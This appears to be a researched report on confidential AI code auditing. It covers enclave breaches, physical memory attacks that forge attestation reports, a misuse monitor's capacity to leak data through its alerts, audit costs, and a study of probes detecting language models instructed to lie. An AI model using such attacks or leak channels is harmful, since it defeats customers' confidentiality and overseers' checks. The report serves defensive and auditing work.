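NEAR AI's enclave was on, but the program inside it was faulty. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker combined flaws in an open-source model server and in NEAR's own proxy to run malicious code. Attestation could not have prevented this, since it correctly identified the vulnerable program. In August, teemoon, which reviews NEAR's software, had warned that the server's control functions could be used without a password, but it missed the two flaws that turned this weakness into a breach.

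A third case involved Venice, which resells enclave services and advertises end-to-end encryption. The researcher KTibow reported in November that Venice's own server could replace the key used to encrypt answers, so an insider could read those answers. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed the problem, including one by Miller. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these services run on, and of no bug-bounty programme that covers them.

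Auditors can copy Moore's method with little effort by putting a decoy password in the repository and setting an alarm on the account it appears to open. The alarm would go off if a thief tried the password, but not if the thief only read the code.

### Misuse monitoring inside an enclave

OpenAI pairs Private Inference with Private Safety Processing (PSP), in which automated systems check for misuse and OpenAI sees only each alert's category and severity. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private-infrastructure team, argues that enclaves and safeguards can support each other, but also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

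Storage is another difficulty because OpenPcc wipes each request, while PSP has to compare stored ones. If PSP decrypts them on an ordinary server, the server's operator may be able to read the code, even if the customer controls the storage. An auditor considering Private Inference should therefore ask whether the monitoring also runs in an attested enclave.

Customers also need to know what the monitor can send out. A provider has reason to keep its misuse classifiers secret, since attackers could use the details to avoid them, but a customer can't easily trust a hidden program that reads all its code. Restricting the alerts limits how much the monitor can leak. With 20 categories and four levels of severity, for example, an alert has 80 possible values and can carry about 6.3 bits. A monitor built to leak data would need about 100 million alerts to send out the running example's whole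 codebase, at four bytes a token, but only 13 to send out a random 12-character password. This is another reason to remove live passwords before an audit, even one inside an enclave.

Updates are another problem because each one changes the monitor's measurement. If the provider updates its classifiers weekly, the customer has to approve a new version each week or accept whatever the provider releases.

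### Attacks on the memory of enclave servers

An enclave encrypts its memory, but the encrypted data still travels between the processor and separate memory chips. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that an attacker can defeat the protection by attaching a cheap device to that connection.

| Attack | Equipment | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel's older SGX enclaves, with DDR4 memory | A key for signing false attestation reports |
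| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | The ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Signing keys, including one for false Intel reports |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM's device behaves normally until the attacker switches it on.

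The attack that Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe in *TEE.fail* matters most to auditors because it affects the processors that current AI enclaves use. They built the device for it from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack works because these processors encrypt the same data the same way each time, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could produce reports that passed as genuine for machines with no protection. They also presented a real Nvidia report from another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads unprotected while appearing to use Nvidia's enclave mode.

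The chip makers do not plan to fix this in existing products. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel considers physical attacks of this type outside what its enclaves are meant to resist, and that Intel told the researchers a software update could not change the encryption. AMD also considers the attack out of scope and planned no firmware update. Nvidia's published threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. In their 2026 summary, Chuang and colleagues expected such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

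*OpenPcc* assumes that the cloud host and the service provider cannot extract the chips' secret keys, even if they work together. Its prototype runs on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, and Chuang and colleagues had already extracted a key from a chip of that generation. A token based on that key would presumably pass the laptop's checks.

### When the operator is the party to exclude

Cloud data centres have guards, biometric locks and cameras, so an outsider would struggle to spend even 15 minutes alone with a server. But the operator's technicians work inside, and the operator controls the software around the enclave, which the TEE.fail attack requires. An enclave therefore protects well against a thief on the network or an engineer with only remote access, but much less against an operator that decides to spy on its customer.

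Attestation doesn't normally show where a machine is or who has custody of it. The Ritual engineer notes that anyone could run Google's published firmware on a suitable Intel server in a basement and get an attestation report that looks like one from Google's data centre. Some services now check the machine's location or accept only listed processors. Intel has designed a signed endorsement that operators can issue for the machines they control. These measures exclude a server in someone's basement, but they rely on what the operator says about its own data centre.

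Random routing limits what one rigged machine can collect. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers, one of them rigged, and the running example's agent sends 100 requests a day for 30 days. The chance that at least one request reaches the rigged server is 1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 95 per cent. On average, three requests would reach it, each carrying about 52,000 tokens of code, so the spy would get less than 1 per cent of the codebase. But a provider that can identify a client's requests could send them all to the rigged machine. A named audit account is therefore a weakness, and a relay that hides the sender helps protect confidentiality.

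Governments can also compel an operator to help. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's enclaves before moving to Apple, described their purpose as making forced disclosure "technically too expensive", a more modest aim than removing the need to trust the host. If a court ordered a provider to start logging prompts inside the enclave, the provider would have to change the program, which would change its measurement. Even if the provider could not warn the client, the client's laptop would stop sending code if it accepted only the old measurement, but not if it accepted every new release.

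### Encrypted computation and proofs

Cryptographic methods can avoid relying on a chip maker, but each one covers only part of the problem and is slow. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted text without decrypting it. *OpenPcc* gives about 0.2 tokens a second for THOR, a 2025 system, and compares this with its own speed on a model of "the same" size. That comparison is too favorable to THOR, whose published test used BERT-base, a model with only about 110 million parameters, and took roughly ten minutes to process 128 tokens. At that rate, reading one day's 400,000 tokens of client code once would take 23 days, with a model far too weak for the job.

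Multi-party computation splits the prompt into pieces that reveal nothing individually and gives them to separate servers, which compute the answer together. PUMA, a 2023 system for three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At that rate, a 1,000-token finding would take about three and a half days. The client also has to trust that the servers' operators won't combine their pieces.

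A zero-knowledge proof addresses a different worry, that a provider or laboratory might claim to have used one model but actually use another. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. It can then prove, without revealing the weights, that the model with that fingerprint produced a given answer. The 2024 paper zkLLM reported generating each proof in under 15 minutes for models with 13 billion parameters. The company making the proof still reads the prompt, so the proof doesn't hide a client's code from it.

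| Method | Largest model in these examples | Speed | Hides code from the provider | Shows which model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (THOR) | 0.11 billion parameters | 0.2 tokens a second | Yes | No |
| Multi-party computation (PUMA) | 7 billion | 5 minutes a token | Yes, unless servers collude | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | 13 billion | Up to 15 minutes a proof | No | Yes |
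| Enclave (Tinfoil) | 744 billion | About 7% slower than normal | Yes, barring physical attacks and software faults | Yes, on the same conditions |

These systems date from 2023 to 2025. Newer ones may be faster, but they would need to improve enormously to run a current auditing model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reaches the same view for models with tens of billions of parameters and recommends enclaves for now.

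Bicakci's own design, meant for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications, would suit a laboratory that audits itself. For each application, the enclave signs a record that links hashes of the submitted file, the model and the scoring rules to the result. A laboratory could produce a similar record for each source file. Outsiders could then confirm that the declared model had read the declared version of the file and that nobody had edited the model's report afterwards, but they would still have to judge whether the model had missed anything.

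## What the same audit costs four kinds of organisation

Keeping audit material private takes money or staff time, and the amount depends on the buyer. The example here is a quarterly review of a million-line codebase, priced for an open-source project, a small security consultancy, a large bank and a frontier AI laboratory. Prices are from October and November 2026, in US dollars unless marked otherwise.

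### The model bill

At 10 tokens a line, the code comes to 10 million tokens, or 2,500 files of 4,000 tokens each. Every quarter the auditing model reads all of it three times. In a screening pass, the auditor sends each file in its own request and asks for likely faults. In two further passes, an agent works through the code 25 files per session, so it can follow a fault from one file to another. Each pass produces 4 million tokens of output, including the model's reasoning.

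An agent resends its whole conversation at each step, which brings the input for one agent pass to 130 million tokens. Caching makes this affordable. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, $10 for tokens it stores in the cache for 30 minutes, $0.40 for tokens it reads back from the cache and $40 for output. With amounts in millions of tokens, the bill is:

screening pass = 10 × $8 + 4 × $40 = $240

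agent pass = 10 × $10 + 120 × $0.40 + 4 × $40 = $308

quarterly total = $240 + 2 × $308 = $856.

The table applies the same method to other models and takes the Claude prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*. It assumes that storing tokens in Fable 5.2's cache costs 1.25 times the input price, as it does for Anthropic's other models.

| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost per quarter |
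|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber (approved users only) | $20 and $100 | $2,380 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | $856 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $808 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $428 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | $214 |

If a client refused caching to protect confidentiality, the Astra bill would rise to $2,640. An auditor who budgets for Fable but lacks special approval may get a weaker model's answers on the most important files, because most applications pass cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 when Fable's safeguards flag them.

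### How the estimate compares with real scans

In *Security is the One AI Workload I Won't Token-Optimise*, velimattiv (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit three internal applications with about 513,000 lines in total. The audits cost roughly A$189 altogether. The figure is approximate because the work ran on subscription credits. The largest application, at 200,000 lines, cost about A$38 to audit, while one of 169,000 lines cost A$104, so the number of lines is a poor guide to the price.

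Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* reports that a simple scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315, or $175 per million lines. On a separate codebase of 50,000 lines, a scan by specialised agents cost $50 and one by Anthropic's Claude Security cost $236. At those rates, a million lines would cost $1,000 and $4,720 respectively.

Contrast expected the agents to cost between $43,000 and $107,000 on the larger codebase, 24 to 59 times what the smaller scan would suggest. This is weak evidence, because Contrast sells a competing kind of security product and based its estimate on a scan it didn't finish, but it does show that the $856 estimate could be much too low for an audit that uses many agents. Buyers may not find out until the bill arrives, because OpenAI did not clearly show the cost of extra agents before a user launched them, according to Forrester's *OpenAI’s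 Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*.

Reading the code three times is reasonable because findings can vary between runs. When Contrast ran its simple scanner three times on the same 50,000 lines, only 6 of roughly 35 distinct findings appeared every time.

Better methods can reduce the cost of an audit. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) found that, across 200 attempts by agents to find vulnerabilities, locating and understanding code used the most tokens. It also tested a way for agents to reuse evidence they had already gathered, which cut costs by 18 per cent for the coding agent Codex and 24 per cent for another, OpenCode. The system in *Antaeus* (2026) chooses which functions and context to send, and spent about $27 per flaw detected, compared with $58 for an ordinary agent.

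*Revelio* (2026) describes a system that uses cheap models to suggest possible faults and stronger ones to confirm them. It found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities for about $300. Running the cheap models on the auditor's own machine could also improve confidentiality, because they would scan the whole codebase there and only the code around suspected faults would go to a provider.

For most buyers, checking the findings costs far more than using the model. Contrast's simple scan produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each and $72 an hour for a security engineer, checking them all would cost about $128,000. More careful scanners report fewer findings. Contrast's results on the smaller codebase work out to 160 per million lines for the specialised agents and 380 for Claude Security. At 200 findings a quarter, checking takes 100 hours and costs $7,200, more than eight times the Astra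 bill.

### What confidentiality adds

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a fee for zero data retention (ZDR), so its main cost is staff and lawyers' time on the application and contracts. A customer that wants OpenAI to keep data in a region outside the United States also has to sign a Modified Retention amendment. The budgets here include 20 hours of legal work for the consultancy and 100 for the bank, at $300 an hour. These hours are guesses, and a bank with a difficult regulator could easily need several times as many.

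ZDR customers who want to avoid stored copies also give up the 50 per cent discount for batch jobs. That discount only suits the screening pass, because an agent has to wait for each reply before it can continue, so the loss is $120 a quarter. OpenAI also takes 40 per cent off eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours. If ZDR traffic qualifies, the loss falls to $24.

OpenAI charges 10 per cent more for regional processing, which adds $86 a quarter. Anthropic has the same surcharge for processing in the United States.

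If the customer stores the prompts for safety monitoring, keeping the quarter's 282 million tokens for a month would cost less than $4, even at OpenAI's file-search storage rate of 10 cents per gigabyte per day. Investigating alerts would cost more, at $360 a quarter if 5 per cent of the 200 agent sessions produce one and each alert takes half an hour.

The laboratory uses its own model, so it avoids these costs but needs someone independent to check the result. The budget allows 40 hours a quarter, at the same $72 an hour, for an outsider to plant faults and read samples.

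| Cost in the first year | Open-source project | Consultancy | Bank | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with batch discount | $2,940 | $2,940 | $2,940 | $2,940 |
| Lost batch discount | – | $480 | $480 | – |
| Regional processing | – | $340 | $340 | – |
| Storage and alerts | – | – | $1,450 | – |
| Legal review | – | $6,000 | $30,000 | – |
| Outside check | – | – | – | $11,520 |
| Checking findings | $28,800 | $28,800 | $28,800 | $28,800 |
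| **Total** | **$31,740** | **$38,560** | **$64,010** | **$43,260** |

The bank pays the most for confidentiality on a single codebase, but most of that is legal review, a cost it can spread over many codebases. If the review covers 100 codebases, it costs $300 per codebase, and the bank's total for confidentiality is about $2,570 per codebase a year. A consultancy with five clients would spend at least $1,200 per client on legal work, or about $2,020 each with its other charges, and more if every client wanted its own contract terms.

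The laboratory's model cost uses OpenAI's list price as a stand-in, but running its own model probably costs the laboratory less. The open-source project may pay no wages, but its volunteers would still need 400 hours a year to check the findings.

### When self-hosting pays

Self-hosting replaces a bill for each token with a fixed cost. It breaks even when

tokens per year = fixed yearly hosting cost ÷ saving per token.

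The saving per token is the provider's average price per token minus the cost of an extra token on the organisation's own server. The Astra audit costs $856 for 282 million tokens, or about $3.04 per million. On a server rented for the whole year, an extra token costs nothing until the server is full.

A compressed version of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used, fits on one server with eight H100 or H200 processors. GMI Cloud lists the H200 at $2.60 an hour, which comes to about $182,000 a year for eight. A quarter of an engineer's time to maintain the server adds $37,500, for a total of about $220,000. The break-even point is then

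$220,000 ÷ $3.04 per million tokens ≈ 72 billion tokens a year.

That is about 257 audits of this size, or 64 codebases reviewed every quarter.

| Server, rented all year, plus a quarter of an engineer | Fixed yearly cost | Audits to match GPT-6.2 Astra | Audits to match GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s at GMI Cloud's price | $220,000 | 257 | 1,027 |
| Eight H100s at AWS's price | $456,000 | 533 | 2,130 |

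The AWS price, $47.757 an hour for a block of eight H100s, comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026. Other offers range widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 per processor-hour in November for the generation that includes the H100 and H200. IntuitionLabs found rates of up to $14.24 at the largest cloud companies in September.

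Buying a server would probably not change the cost much. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $5.7 million to buy and install a rack of 72 newer Nvidia processors, and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run it. Eight of those processors, at a ninth of the rack's costs, would come to about $185,000 to $204,000 a year, including running costs, if the purchase price were spread over four years.

One server could barely handle 257 audits a year. At 118 tokens a second, the fastest single-user speed Phala Cloud reports, writing one audit's output takes about 28 hours, so 257 audits would take roughly 7,300 of the year's 8,760 hours. Running several sessions at once would leave time for reading the code. To match Sol's price, the server would have to run more than three sessions at full speed all year, which it may not be able to do.

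With only one codebase to review, the server would generate output for less than five days a year and be idle for most of the rest. Each audit would cost about $55,000.

A consultancy can avoid most of this by renting a server only when it needs one. Three days on AWS's eight-processor block cost about $3,440, roughly $2,600 more per audit than the Astra bill. This would keep the client's code from a model provider, though AWS would still operate the machine. The extra cost is small compared with the $15,000 to $30,000 that velimattiv gives as the price of a two-week outside penetration test.

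The formula also assumes that both models do equally good work. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) compared them on one type of access fault. GLM-5.2 found 16.0 per cent of the known faults at $4.29 a run, and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2 per cent at $22.23. GPT-5.6 Terra cost less than GLM-5.2, at $2.84, and found 29.4 per cent. GLM-5.2's F1 score was 26.8 per cent, well below the 39 per cent in Semgrep's earlier test.

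Semgrep also found that the software around a model could matter more than the model. The share of faults that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied by a factor of 6.5 across three setups. A firm that self-hosts could therefore recover some of the lost performance by choosing the model's context well, but it would have to pay engineers to do this.

With continuous scanning, a much smaller team could break even on self-hosting. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, by the security company Tenable, estimated that continuous scanning could cost up to $500,000 a year in tokens per full-time employee. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, the same use would cost about $160,000, so two such employees would spend more than the price of a server. For a bank or laboratory with many engineers, self-hosting could make sense on price alone,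 if an open-weight model were good enough.

### Donated scans and privileged access

An open-source project has already published its code, so a provider's 30-day log reveals little that isn't already public, except faults the project has not yet fixed. The project may also get free scanning through programmes such as Project Glasswing and Patch the Planet. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) describes Glasswing as an urgent attempt to use Claude Mythos Preview for defence.

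Forrester reported that Anthropic limited access to that model to 12 founding partners and 40 other vetted organisations. A project outside that group could have its code scanned with the model only if one of those organisations chose to do it.

A free scan also leaves the volunteers with the more laborious part of the work, which is confirming and fixing the faults. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that sorting by the model's own severity ratings would have put the wrong bugs at the top of the queue. A project with two maintainers may benefit more from ten confirmed faults with suggested fixes than from 500 unconfirmed ones.

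Anthropic's verification programme for security work has several levels of access. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers who apply as individuals can get only the Defense level. According to Anthropic, Team plans are also limited to that level, while Enterprise and API customers can apply for all levels. A small consultancy may therefore do better with an API account than a Team plan. On Amazon Bedrock, the programme is for customers who already have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic's customer-held monitoring system.

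Large companies had the most influence over the confidential terms. Anthropic says it discussed EFS with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. In Help Net Security's report, Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, says, "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them".

This probably made EFS better for banks without making it unsuitable for others. But a bank already has lawyers, a cloud account with its own encryption keys, and people to investigate alerts. EFS itself is free, so the inequality comes mostly from the cost of having these and from who qualifies. A consultancy may meet Anthropic's technical requirements and still be unsure whether work on clients' code is eligible for interim ZDR.

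Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention small audit firms or non-profit evaluators, and it gives no approval rates. We would need a survey of such organisations to know whether providers turn them down more often than they do large companies. Non-profits may pay less, because Anthropic says that academic and research discounts may be available. It negotiates volume discounts individually.

### Whether more data can replace access

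Some auditors cannot examine a model's internals at any price, because the developer refuses to give them access. If an auditor could reach the same conclusion by asking more questions or using a better analysis tool, the developer could keep more of the model private.

In November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this trade on three audit tasks. For each task they trained a probe, a small neural network that examines information from the model under audit and predicts whether something is wrong. They varied three things:

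- **access**, from the model's final answer alone, through its numerical confidence in that answer, to the activations in its hidden layers;
- **data**, the number of queries the auditor could make;
- **compute**, the number of parameters in the probe.

They trained and tested a probe at every combination, repeating each one 64 times with different random choices. If two combinations gave equally good results, an auditor could trade one resource for the other.

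The fairness task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. For a group label *a* and a model *f*, the gap is

Δ = | average of *f*(*x*) when *a* = 1 − average of *f*(*x*) when *a* = 0 |.

If a model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps and measured the average error in the probe's estimates.

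In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. To make these substitutions hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose a similar input with the opposite answer and about the same confidence. The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probes had to recognise replies in which a model, instructed to deceive, gave a wrong answer to a question it normally answered correctly.

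Goyal and colleagues scored manipulation and lie detection by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 for each model |
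| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | AUROC rises by about 0.19 | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer |
| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
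| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 | Little | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

Data and compute could largely replace access when measuring fairness. The fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's answers, so an auditor who collects enough answers has nearly everything needed to calculate it.

For manipulation, a probe that saw only final answers scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. Any single answer is plausible, and the evidence of the substitution is in the numbers that produced it. Access to even the layer closest to the input raised the score by 0.05, probably because that layer retains details of the input that later layers discard. An auditor who suspects a developer of substituting answers should therefore focus on negotiating access, because a larger token budget won't help.

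Lie detection needed only limited access to the model. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer closest to the output. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, it was 0.98. Collecting the larger set would be cheap, at about $84 for 3,000 replies of 500 tokens to prompts of 1,000 tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer could offer that one layer and keep the others private without weakening the audit much. Mistral's model was an exception, since deeper layers kept improving the score and more data could make up for having no hidden layers.

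The lie-detection results depended heavily on the kind of lie. With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. More transcripts usually made this worse, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average when the probes had access to hidden layers. The probes may have learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be absent if a model lied without being told to.

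The experiment shows roughly which resource matters for which task, but it can't be used to set how much of one resource should substitute for another in a contract. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features. The charts that compare resources show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes every combination look somewhat better than an auditor should expect. Other kinds of probe might do better with the same resources.

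"Compute" here also refers to a much smaller amount than in the cost comparison. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, while GLM-5.2 has nearly four million times as many. Goyal and colleagues measured how large a detector an auditor needs to train, not the cost of having a frontier model read a million lines of code.
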